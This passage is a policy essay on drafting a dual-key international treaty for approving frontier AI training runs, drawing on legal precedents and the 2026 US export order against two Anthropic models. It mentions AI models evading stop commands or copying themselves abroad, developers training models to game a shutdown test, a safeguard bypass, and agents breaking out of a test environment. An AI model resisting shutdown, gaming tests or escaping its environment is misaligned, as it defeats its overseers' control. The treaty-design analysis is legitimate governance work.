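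These rules provide less evidence than you'd expect from how many there are. A federal judge threw out the 2020 rule in 2021, the Supreme Court revived it in 2022, and the EPA replaced it in 2023. The 2026 rule hasn't taken effect. Nobody has reliably counted unjustified refusals under both a narrow rule and a wide one.

Even so, some effects are predictable from the content of the rules. Limiting review to the discharge would have excluded Washington's complaints about trains, but it would not have addressed New York's complaint about missing data. The 2026 rule addresses that complaint through other provisions, which set one checklist of information for every request and stop states from asking applicants to withdraw and resubmit.

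The federal government also has a conflict of interest in writing these rules, because it issues the permits that states may block and benefits from narrowing their veto whenever it favours a project. An AI treaty should prevent the home state from narrowing the international body's veto in the same way. If the two approvers disagree about what a criterion covers, a tribunal should decide, and neither approver should be able to settle the question by issuing a regulation.

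### One water standard, opposite answers

The Northeast Supply Enhancement (NESE) pipeline shows how much discretion a narrow criterion can leave. It would carry gas from Pennsylvania through New Jersey and under Raritan Bay to New York City. New York refused it three times before approving it on 7 November 2025. New Jersey, which had refused it twice, approved it later the same day.

President Trump says New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, "caved" and accepted the pipeline so that work on an offshore wind farm could resume. *Appeals court tosses case challenging New York permits for NESE pipeline* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Hochul denies making such a deal. *US appeals court deals blow to natural gas pipeline* (Misdary, 2026) reports that both states moved quickly under pressure from the Trump administration.

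The courts nevertheless found lawful explanations for the change. The Second Circuit upheld New York's approval in August 2026, and Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs NY Water Permit For Pipeline Project* reports that the court thought the regulators had justified their reversal. In New Jersey's case, environmental groups pointed out that the pipeline company, Transco, had called its 2025 application "essentially identical" to the one from 2020. The Third Circuit replied that the relevant comparison was with 2019, when New Jersey had refused because it lacked data. Transco had since supplied a monitoring plan and a model of how dredging would spread contaminants.

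New data and political pressure could both have influenced the decision. If an approver has a defensible technical reason, a court can uphold the decision without learning whether that reason was the real one. Judges often prefer not to examine motive, as in 1983, when the US Supreme Court accepted California's economic reasons for halting new nuclear plants.

New Jersey's second refusal raises a different problem for dual-key approval. In 2020 the state refused NESE solely because New York had refused it the same day. Without an endpoint in New York, the company couldn't show the "compelling public need" that New Jersey's wetlands rules required. If New York's refusal had been pretextual, New Jersey would have acted on the pretext without sharing New York's motive. An AI treaty should therefore require each approver to make its own finding and bar it from treating the other's refusal as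 proof of danger.

### What a number allows a court to check

The Third Circuit cancelled New Jersey's approval even though it rejected the argument that the reversal was arbitrary. One of its reasons concerned DDE, a breakdown product of the pesticide DDT. Transco's model predicted up to 0.003 micrograms of DDE per litre 500 feet from the dredging, more than thirteen times New Jersey's human health limit of 0.00022.

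The state had ordered slower dredging, which might have brought the figure down, but nobody had recalculated it. New Jersey had also let Transco finish important monitoring plans later and didn't require the state's approval of them before dredging began. New York's certificate, by contrast, set limits for about a dozen pollutants and provided for an independent monitor who could stop the work. The Third Circuit refused to reconsider its ruling in October, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *3rd Circuit Denies Rehearing; NESE Pipeline Timeline Now at Risk* (2026), so New Jersey has to decide again.

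The judges could compare the prediction with the limit and ask for an explanation without having to find out why New Jersey had approved the pipeline. A numerical limit protects against approvals made under pressure as well as pretextual refusals, and an AI body would face pressure both to approve and to refuse.

### How Australia's salmon ban gave itself away

An approver can also use a real risk as a pretext by treating one applicant more strictly than others who pose the same risk. The World Trade Organization (WTO) dealt with this in *Australia–Salmon*, a case Canada brought against Australia's ban on uncooked salmon imports.

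Australia said the ban kept out fish diseases. WTO rules allow a country to protect animal health and choose how much protection it wants. A closed list of permitted grounds would have included disease, so it wouldn't have helped Canada.

But Australia admitted other fish. Fishermen could import frozen herring for bait, and hobbyists could import live ornamental fish, although both could carry diseases at least as dangerous as those in salmon. Under Article 5.5 of the WTO's agreement on health measures, a complainant has to establish three things:

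- the country chose different levels of protection in comparable situations
- the difference was arbitrary or unjustifiable
- the result was discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against Australia in 1998, relying on several warning signs, including the large difference between Australia's treatment of salmon and of the other fish. A 1995 draft report by Australian officials had favoured letting salmon in under certain conditions, but the final 1996 version recommended keeping the ban without adequately explaining the change. Australia also had no similarly strict controls on moving salmon within the country. No single sign proved a protectionist motive, and Australia hadn't admitted to one, but the Appellate Body found that the signs together showed a disguised restriction on trade.

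It also held that Australia had no proper risk assessment. The 1996 report identified diseases that salmon might carry, but did not properly evaluate how likely they were to enter and spread. Someone reviewing an AI model could make the same mistake by describing a frightening way for the model to escape control without estimating how likely that is. The one-in-ten threshold in the sample clause guards against this.

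A drafter could adapt the WTO's test with one more paragraph in the sample clause:

> 7. The Body may not refuse a run because of a listed harm if it has already approved a run with an equal or higher forecast for that harm, unless it identifies a relevant difference between the two runs.

Suppose the body approves one developer's run with a 9.5 percent chance of reaching the biological danger line, after deciding that some of the forecast was too pessimistic, and then refuses a rival's run with a forecast of 10.5 percent. Paragraph 7 as written wouldn't apply, because the second forecast is higher. A tribunal could still ask whether the body had adjusted both forecasts in the same way, so the body should keep a record of every adjustment.

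Comparison has limits in AI. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so there may be no similar case. The leading developer's next run will often be the largest anyone has attempted, and a body that wanted to hold that company back could truthfully say it had never approved a run that large. Developers also keep their training methods secret, so a tribunal might need to examine two rivals' methods in private to decide whether their runs were alike.

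WTO disputes are also slow. Canada complained in 1995, and a WTO panel was still finding fault with Australia's revised rules in 2000. A frontier developer that won its case after five years would have gained almost nothing, so an AI tribunal would have to rule within weeks.

### Loss of control is harder to define than dirty water

Unlike DDE, which a chemist in any country can measure, loss of control has no unit of measurement. The sample clause describes it as a model acting against its operators' instructions and keeping them from stopping it. That description could cover both a coding agent that ignores one stop command in a test and a system that copies itself to servers abroad and resists every attempt to delete it.

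One vague criterion can remove much of the protection that three narrow ones provide. Suppose each of the four harms in the sample clause had a 0.05 chance of giving cover for a pretextual denial. The chance that at least one did would be 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). If the figure for loss of control were 0.4 instead, that chance would be 49% (1 − 0.95³ × 0.6), the same as for the three vague criteria in the earlier table. These numbers are invented too, but officials looking for a pretext would start with the criterion that is hardest to disprove.

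The list should include loss of control, because it is one of the main reasons for having an international approver. The drafter should define it as far as possible by observable behaviour. For instance, Annex A could require 1,000 trials in which operators tell the partly trained model to stop, and set the danger line at ten trials in which the model disables or evades the command.

The body would also have to fix the number of test rounds in advance. Otherwise, a reviewer could keep testing until the model failed and use even a precise threshold to justify a pretextual denial. Suppose a model evades the command in 0.8 percent of trials, which is below the threshold. It would still fail by chance, with ten or more evasions, in about 28 percent of test rounds. If officials could run three rounds and use the worst, their chance of getting a failing result would be about 63 percent (1 − 0.72³).

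Such a test could also measure the wrong thing precisely. A model might obey stop commands in the laboratory but resist them when it has access to real money and computers. If the treaty allowed refusals only on the test score, the body would have to approve the run when a model passed, even if an honest reviewer had good reasons to worry about it. That rule might also lead developers to train their models to do well on that test.

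Expert judgement is therefore harder to exclude here than it was for water pollution. The treaty could let the body refuse a run that passed the test, but only if three-quarters of its members agreed that specific evidence made the score unreliable. The refusal could last 90 days, while independent scientists designed a better test and applied it to both the developer's model and comparable models from other developers. A state trying to hold back a rival would then need many allies, and its own developers' models might fail the new test.

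## Limit the grounds left to the home state

A closed list restrains only the international body. Officials in the home state can also have improper motives, such as punishing a company that criticises them, helping its competitor, or keeping a useful model away from foreigners. If the treaty lets them refuse a run on any ground, they could act on these motives without needing a pretext.

Some criteria must still be reserved, meaning that only the home state may apply them. The main candidates are security clearance, export control, labour protection and consumer protection. There are good reasons to keep all four national, but a drafter can still limit how the home state applies them.

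### What the four reserved matters cover

A security clearance is a government's permission to see secrets, granted after officials check a person's criminal record, debts and foreign contacts. On this ground, the home state could refuse a training run until everyone with access to the weights has been cleared, or require the developer to move someone to other work.

A foreign body would have to read the files to decide such cases, and a spy could use them to find people to bribe or blackmail. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. A treaty body would hold far fewer records, but they would cover people whom rival intelligence services especially want to recruit.

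Security clearance is also easy to abuse. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a federal employment board could not review the substance of a decision to deny a clearance. Officials who wanted to stall a developer could delay its chief scientist's clearance for months.

Export controls let a state require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. US law also covers deemed exports, in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. For a training run, the state could require a licence for each foreign researcher who handles the weights, or for copying the weights to a data centre in another country. Indirect access can also count, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to check whether their internal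 tools pass requests from foreign staff to a controlled model.

A foreign body that decided these cases would choose who receives the home state's technology, and its members might include the countries that the controls target. The choice is hard even for one government. William Reinsch, a former head of US export administration, explains in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that loose controls can let an adversary obtain military technology, while strict ones cost companies the sales that pay for new products and encourage buyers to look elsewhere. The home state bears much of the harm from either mistake.

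A state can use labour law to make employers consult their staff before introducing AI, limit automated monitoring, or pay for retraining. Germany gives works councils, which represent employees, a say over technology that monitors staff, but most American workplaces have no such council. An international reviewer would have to pick one of these systems or invent another.

Consumer law lets a state require age checks, warnings or refunds, and ban products that mislead people. As with the companion chatbot, the state where the customers live needs this power, and that often isn't the home state. A treaty should therefore leave every state free to regulate products in its own market, whoever trained the model.

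Labour and consumer law mostly matter after training, so the home state would rarely need them to refuse a training run. Clearance and export control apply during training. A government can also keep its evidence secret most easily when it refuses on these two grounds, so they need the most careful limits.

### An unlimited reserve moves the pretext problem

A narrow international list protects a developer from foreign rivals but not from its own government. With the three sharp criteria in the earlier example, hostile officials would find a usable pretext in only 14 percent of cases. But if the home state can refuse a run for "national security" and nobody may question the decision, its officials have a pretext in every case.

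The home state's power to refuse a run could undermine what other governments agreed to, though they might not mind it at first. A refusal can't start an epidemic, and a state that stops its own company's run mostly hurts itself. But the home state could refuse only foreign-owned developers, or threaten a refusal until a developer sold it a stake. It could also approve a run and then cite security to withhold the finished model from countries that had joined the treaty partly to get access.

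Governments resist outside review of their national security decisions. WTO rules include an exception for a country's essential security interests, and in 2019 a WTO panel held that it could review Russia's use of that exception. When another panel ruled against American steel and aluminium tariffs in 2022, the United States rejected the ruling and denied that the WTO could review its security decisions.

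A treaty body that tried to judge whether a threat was real would probably meet the same resistance. Governments may more readily accept rules on how they use the security ground, such as a duty to give reasons or to treat similar companies alike. EU law contains two models for a limited reserve, which restrict the state in different ways.

### How the EU AI Act divides power

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act divides control of AI between a central authority and 27 states, but it isn't a dual-key regime because the Commission doesn't approve training runs.

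Article 2(3) leaves national security to the member states. It also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act still covers a chatbot sold to the public, even if an intelligence agency also uses it.

Article 2(11) lets states keep or pass laws that protect workers better when employers use AI. This exception is usefully narrow, since states can use it only to increase protection and only to regulate how employers use AI. A government couldn't rely on it to stop a developer from training a model.

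The Act sets no similar limits on the national security reserve, though other EU law sets one. In a 2020 case about a British rule that made telecoms companies hand data to intelligence agencies, the EU's Court of Justice held that a state can't escape EU law just by saying that a measure protects national security. A treaty that copied the Act's wording would contain the broad reserve but lack the EU court that limits it.

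### How EU merger law limits its member states

The EU Merger Regulation is closer to dual-key approval because states can obstruct a deal that the Commission has cleared. The Commission alone reviews the largest mergers for their effects on competition, but Article 21(4) lets a member state act to protect other legitimate interests. The Regulation recognises three: public security, plurality of media ownership, and prudential rules, which keep banks and insurers sound.

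A state that wants to protect any other interest must tell the Commission first and wait for its decision, which is due within 25 working days. Even a measure that protects a recognised interest must be appropriate and compatible with EU law, so it can't discriminate or go further than necessary.

This is a closed list with a procedure for adding to it. Unlike the AI Act's security reserve, it requires a state to justify what it did as well as name the subject.

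Hungary tested the rule in 2021. Vienna Insurance Group (VIG), an Austrian insurer, had agreed to buy the Dutch insurer Aegon's businesses in Hungary, Poland, Romania and Turkey for €830 million. The deal would have made VIG the market leader in Hungary, according to the Budapest Business Journal. On 6 April, Hungary's interior minister blocked the Hungarian part under emergency legislation. The Commission cleared the wider deal without conditions on 12 August and opened an investigation into the veto in October, as IEU Monitoring reports.

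In February 2022 the Commission ruled that the veto broke Article 21. Hungary hadn't notified the Commission and hadn't shown that the measure was justified, suitable and proportionate. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that the Commission could not see how the purchase threatened "a fundamental interest of society", and that it gave Hungary until 18 March to withdraw the veto.

By then, VIG had agreed to share ownership of its Hungarian operations with the state to save the deal, so Hungary gained a stake even though it lost the legal argument. The ruling came more than ten months after the veto, and a company that needs permission may bargain rather than wait that long.

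Italy's conditions on UniCredit's bid for Banco BPM are harder to judge. The government imposed them in April 2025 under its "golden power" law. One condition required UniCredit to leave Russia, and the government justified it by saying that Banco BPM's savers should not end up supporting Russia's economy during the war in Ukraine. Other conditions covered the banks' ratio of loans to deposits, their project finance, and the Italian investments of Anima, Banco BPM's asset manager. Brown and Butler (2025) report that the decision was controversial because both banks are Italian and there was no apparent security threat.

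That July, an administrative court in Lazio, the region around Rome, struck down the conditions on loan ratios and project finance but upheld those on Russia and Anima (Fortune, 2025). A government can thus have a defensible security reason for one condition and attach others that look more like economic policy. A reviewer needs to check each condition separately, because asking only whether the case involved national security would let all of them through.

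Two days after the court published its decision, the Commission preliminarily concluded that Italy had violated Article 21. UniCredit withdrew its bid eight days later and blamed the golden power restrictions, according to Fortune's *UniCredit withdraws offer to buy rival Banco BPM, blaming Italy’s government* (2025). It later dropped its appeal, and Italy's highest administrative court closed the case in May 2026.

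Besides challenging the conditions, the Commission sent Italy a formal letter in late 2025 about the golden power law itself. D’Amario, Valoti and Lobaccaro attribute the law's January 2026 reform to the EU proceedings, so even an unfinished case can put pressure on a government. On 30 November 2026, a Commission spokesperson said it would use "every tool available, including enforcement actions" to remove barriers to mergers, as The News International's *EU commission promises ‘enforcement actions’ against Italy* (2026) reports. A day later both proceedings were still open, and the Commission could not say when the UniCredit one would end, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *UniCredit*.

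Both cases show that Article 21(4) gives reviewers good questions to ask, but that the answers arrive too late to help the company. A frontier developer would have even less time, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

### How two Anthropic models disappeared for 18 days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against such use, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners to help them defend their systems. American and British government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

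Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of the safeguards. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees and foreign government testers. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

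Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June that let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 resumed the next day.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

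Officials said they feared hostile users would bypass the safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials claim that the bypass gave access to the stronger model's full cyber abilities and that the company didn't take their request seriously.

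Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, known flaws. The government had given it only verbal evidence. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details when they asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic also argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness like this, no developer could release a new one.

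Some of the disagreement may be about what Anthropic refused. Bove, citing Politico, reports that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. Anthropic could have offered to fix Fable and still refused to withdraw it.

The technical dispute is harder to resolve. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

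These results make the immediate danger look small. But a bypass can be more worrying in a stronger model even if it produces the same output as in a weaker one, because the next bypass might release abilities that the weaker model doesn't have. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests. The government thus got a real improvement, but it's unclear whether it needed to cut off every foreign user to get it.

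### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter.

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
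- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second ground fits the order badly because it concerns particular countries, while the order covered people from all countries. Under the order, a Canadian programmer needed a licence, as did a Russian intelligence officer.

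Both grounds also require an export. A Fable 5 user sends requests over the internet and receives answers, but never receives the weights or the source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using cloud software remotely is not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

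The department has two reasonable arguments. The first is that access gradually gives away some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing this to object code, the form of a program that computers run. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code to the source code, yet the rules on deemed exports don't cover object code.

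The second argument is that some answers are themselves controlled technology, if they contain the information needed to build a cyber weapon. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers this arguable and calls the order's legal basis plausible. But the argument would more easily justify blocking those answers than blocking all foreigners, including those who use the model for ordinary tasks. The department would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

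No court settled any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model that runs in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The government could therefore use the same theory again.

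### Was the order retaliation?

Some people suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic, because the two were already in a bitter dispute. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. In August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled the label illegal. According to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), she found that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government.

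That ruling is strong evidence of hostility in one department, but it didn't concern the June order, which came from another. Other signs bear more directly on the order. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it publicly, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, found the order "baffling". The government was also loosening controls on advanced chips for China while it cut its allies off from the models.

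Other evidence points the other way. The complaint came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. The Commerce Department worked with Anthropic on a technical fix and lifted the controls in less than three weeks, while the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic continued. Tech Policy Press describes an unconfirmed, single-source report suggesting that officials also worried about a China-linked group that had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with it.

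OpenAI's experience is the best evidence that officials weren't concerned only with Anthropic. In late June it released GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. But the government made that request before a launch, whereas its order to Anthropic took a product away from existing customers. The request also came about two weeks after the order, so it can't show how officials would have treated OpenAI on 12 June.

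This evidence doesn't prove retaliation, and officials could have been both worried about the bypass and glad to act against Anthropic. Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, but he argues that the government needed a proper process for testing the claim either way. A drafter can take the same approach, because a good limit on the reserve should work even when nobody can establish the motive.

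### What each kind of reserve would have changed

Suppose a dual-key treaty had been in force in June 2026, and its rules had also covered access to finished models.

| Feature of the June order | Reserve like the AI Act's for national security | Reserve like Article 21(4) |
|---|---|---|
| National security as the ground | The United States could act without international review | The United States could act at once, because public security is a recognised interest |
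| A ban that covered every foreign person | No need to justify the scope | The United States would have to explain why a narrower order, for example one limited to China and Russia, was not enough |
| No details for Anthropic | No duty to give any | The United States would need to give a reviewer enough evidence to defend the order |
| No similar order for comparable models | No need to explain the difference | A reviewer could ask whether the order was discriminatory |
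| 18 days without the models | No change | Probably no change, because the review would take longer |

The first kind of reserve would have left the outcome entirely to the US government. Adding a court like the EU's would help only if it could rule quickly.

The second kind would have made the government defend the order's reach, its weakest point, which might have led officials to write a narrower order from the start. But it would not have restored access sooner if the reviewer worked at the Commission's pace, and a government that expected to lift an order within weeks could ignore a ruling due the following year.

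Neither reserve would have prevented the first few days of the shutdown, and a treaty shouldn't try to. If a bypass did release dangerous abilities, the home state would need to act before anyone could hold a hearing.

### Define export control in the treaty

If a treaty reserved "export control" to the home state without defining it, the term's meaning would depend on the country. Suppose one home state requires a licence only when a developer copies a model's weights to another country, and a second requires one whenever a foreigner uses the model, as the June order did. The first state's developers could serve foreign customers from data centres at home without a licence, while the second's might need one for every foreign user. Either government could also widen its definition after joining. The treaty therefore needs its own definition, which could cover transfers of weights, source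 code and training methods but leave out ordinary use of a hosted model. A state that wanted to restrict ordinary use would then have to justify the restriction separately.

### A clause for the home state

The sample clause could continue with four paragraphs that borrow Article 21(4)'s questions but replace its slow procedure.

> 8. Each home state shall publish a schedule of the grounds on which it may refuse a training run, restrict access to a finished model, or attach conditions to either. It may add a ground with six months' notice, but may not apply the new ground to an application it has already received.
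> 9. The home state shall give the developer written reasons and evidence for any refusal, restriction or condition, which shall go no further than its ground requires.
> 10. The home state shall treat developers alike if their models pose the same risk.
> 11. If the home state withholds evidence for reasons of national security, it shall show that evidence to an independent judge with security clearance. The judge shall decide within ten days whether the state has complied with paragraphs 8 to 10. The refusal, restriction or condition may stay in force until then.

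Paragraph 8 lets each state write its own schedule, because governments would be unlikely to let a foreign body choose their domestic policies. The paragraph still stops a state from inventing a ground to use against one unpopular company. The schedule should include serious dangers to life that the international list omits, because the home state could not otherwise act on the international body's warnings about them.

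The paragraph also covers finished models. If it covered only training, a government could approve a run to satisfy the treaty and then use export controls to make the resulting model worthless.

A state could put "national security" in its schedule without defining it, and many would, so paragraphs 9 and 10 would have to provide most of the protection. They would work better with an agreed measure of danger. After the June order, Anthropic proposed scoring each safeguard bypass on four things: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A developer shouldn't write the scale used to judge its own products, but independent scientists could adapt this one. A judge could then ask why a state had banned one model but left another with the same score on sale.

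Paragraph 11 provides for a judge from the home state because no government would show its intelligence files to a foreign tribunal. In some immigration cases, Britain already lets security-cleared lawyers called special advocates see secret evidence and argue on behalf of a person who can't see it. A developer could have a similar advocate.

On the June timetable, the judge would have ruled by 22 June, eight days before the government lifted the controls. The ruling might have let Anthropic's foreign employees and customers in allied countries return while the ban on China and Russia continued. That gain would have been modest, and Anthropic would still have struggled to check nationalities. The larger effect might have come earlier, when officials were deciding how much to ban and knew that a judge would read their evidence within ten days.

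This protection depends on independent courts. Judge Lin's ruling shows that an American judge can reject a national security claim by the Pentagon. In a country where judges answer to the government, paragraph 11 would give a developer little protection, and other states could hold that government only to the published schedule.

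## Handle risks that both approvers may examine

Paragraph 8 of the sample clause lets the home state list serious dangers to life among its own grounds, and paragraph 1 lets the international body refuse a run over some of the same dangers. Better wording can't remove this overlap, because a model that could shut down power grids abroad could do the same at home, and an epidemic that begins with a model's help could start in any country.

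A drafter could end the overlap only by barring one approver from judging the risk. If only the international body could judge cyberattacks, the home state would have to allow a run that it believed would endanger its own hospitals. Leaving that judgment to the home state alone would give other countries no say in a danger they share. Theft of model weights, which the sorting table marks as disputed, is even harder to assign to one approver.

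### Four ways to manage overlap

| Method | How it would work for cyber risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| By question | The international body asks about essential services abroad, and the home state asks about people at home | One test result often bears on both questions |
| By purpose | Both examine the same capability, but the international body may act only to prevent mass harm | Officials can disguise their purpose |
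| By stage | One approver decides before training and the other before release | The harm may happen before the second approver's turn |
| By binding finding | One approver decides how dangerous the model is, and the other has to accept the answer | The first approver's error, or its lie, binds the second |

The sorting table divides the criteria by question, which reduces overlap. Two approvers with different questions may still need the same evidence and interpret it differently.

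Dividing approval by stage is simple because the approvers never work on the same decision. But a thief can copy the weights during training, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems from inside a test environment. An approver that acted only at release would be too late to prevent either. Reversing the order doesn't help much, because an international body that decided only before training would never see test results from the finished model.

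Governments have tried the other two methods. The United States has divided regulation of nuclear power by purpose, and the EU has used binding findings for genetically modified crops.

### Safety for Washington, economics for the states

In 1976 California halted new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of their spent fuel. Utilities argued that the Atomic Energy Act did not allow such a law. In *Pacific Gas & Elec. v. Energy Resources Comm'n* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court said that the federal government has complete control of radiological safety, while the states decide whether they need more electricity, what kind of plant should produce it, how to use their land and what customers should pay.

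Under this division, a state can't halt construction because it thinks reactors are unsafe, even if the halt doesn't conflict with any specific federal rule. California won because a committee of its legislature had called the waste problem "largely economic". A plant with nowhere to send spent fuel might run out of storage and have to shut down, at great cost.

The Court accepted this explanation and declined to look for a hidden motive. Legislators vote for the same law for different reasons, so a single motive is hard to find. The justices also thought the search would be pointless, because California could have stopped each plant anyway by deciding that it didn't need the electricity. Similarly, if a home state has a wide list of grounds for refusing AI training, forbidding it one purpose would change little, because it could refuse on another ground.

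### How courts came to look at motive

Other legislatures also learned from the 1983 ruling which reasons to give for their laws. In 2006 Vermont passed Act 160, which required its only nuclear plant, Vermont Yankee, to close in March 2012 unless the legislature voted to keep it open. The legislature could close the plant by not voting, and courts would then have no vote to review. Vermont's stated aims were cheaper power and a more varied supply.

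In *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee LLC v. Shumlin* (2013), the Second Circuit first considered whether closing the plant would serve those aims. Vermont Yankee sold its power on an open wholesale market and supplied about a third of the state's electricity. Vermont's utilities could already buy from cheaper or greener producers, so they would gain little from a closure. California's customers in the 1970s had no such choice and would probably have paid for any rise in their local utility's costs.

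The judges then turned to the legislative record, which included many hours of audio recordings. After learning that federal law ruled out safety as a reason, a committee chair had replied, "Okay, let's find another word for safety." Another legislator had said that "we carefully don't use that word here." The Second Circuit concluded that the law's primary purpose was safety and struck the law down. Less than two weeks later the owner, Entergy, announced it would close the plant anyway, because cheap natural gas had made it unprofitable.

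Evidence this plain is rare. Officials who have read the ruling will probably have the same conversation somewhere without a microphone.

### Why some judges refused

Virginia has the country's largest known uranium deposit but bans mining it. The federal government does not regulate mining on private land, but it does regulate the later steps of milling (extracting the uranium from the ore) and storing the radioactive waste. A company that wanted to mine the deposit argued that Virginia had banned mining in order to prevent those later steps.

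In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), six of the nine justices upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining, but those six split evenly over how to treat the legislature's motive.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for three justices, thought courts in such cases should look at what a state did, not why. He argued that if judges looked for motives, legislators would stop debating openly and might have to testify about their thinking. Courts could also uphold one state's law and strike down an identical law in another state. He asked how many members of a legislature must have an improper motive before a court can attribute it to all of them.

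Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and two other justices agreed that Virginia's motive didn't matter, because federal law leaves this kind of mining to the states. But they thought that Gorsuch's warnings went well beyond the case and that courts may sometimes need to ask why a state passed a law.

Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting with two colleagues, argued that a state that disliked federal safety rules could defeat them by regulating a related activity, so long as it was not "boneheaded enough" to put its real purpose in the law. Utah had already tried to keep out a storage site for spent nuclear fuel, partly by restricting the police, fire and rubbish services that the local county could provide. Hammond (2019), in *Virginia's Moratorium on Uranium Mining Is Not Pre-empted*, found no clear answer in the three opinions on what role a legislature's purpose should play.

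Gorsuch's question would be just as awkward for an AI treaty body. Suppose its council has 15 members and votes nine to six to refuse a run. Five of the nine fear a cyberattack, and four want to slow a rival's developer. Most of the votes for refusal had a proper motive, but the refusal would have failed without the four that did not. A tribunal could defend finding the council's "primary purpose" either proper or improper.

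### Judging the effect instead

In *Holtec International et al v. The State Of New York* (2025), Judge Kenneth Karas avoided basing his decision on motive. The last reactor at Indian Point, a nuclear plant on the Hudson River, closed in 2021. Holtec, which is dismantling the plant, planned to treat the plant's waste water and release it into the river. The water would still contain tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that treatment can't practically remove. The estimated radiation exposure was about a thousandth of the federal safety limit.

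A state senator first proposed a general ban on radioactive discharges, citing public health. A second bill, which became law in August 2023, covered only the Hudson and only plants being dismantled. Its findings concerned property values and the local economy. The sponsors argued that public fear of the water would do economic damage, and one of them told the Senate that the bill was "not about the health".

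Karas called the question of motive close and could not conclude that the legislature's primary purpose was improper. He still struck the law down under a second test, from the 1990 Supreme Court case *English v. General Electric*. Under that test, a state law fails if it has a "direct and substantial effect" on nuclear operators' decisions about radiological safety. New York's law would have forced Holtec to dispose of the water another way, such as by evaporating it or by mixing it with clay and trucking it away. Holtec did not have to prove that the alternatives were more dangerous.

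New York appealed the following month (Goldberg, 2025, *NY Appeals Ruling That Nuke Discharge Law Is Preempted*). The Second Circuit had still not decided the case in June 2026 (Averbach, 2026, *Why Nuclear Licensees Must Watch 2nd Circ.'s Holtec Review*).

A drafter shouldn't copy this test into an AI treaty, even though an effect is easier to establish than a motive. Almost every national safety rule affects how a developer deals with catastrophic risk. If the international body had sole charge of that subject, as the US federal government has of nuclear safety, the developer's home country could lose rules that protect its own people.

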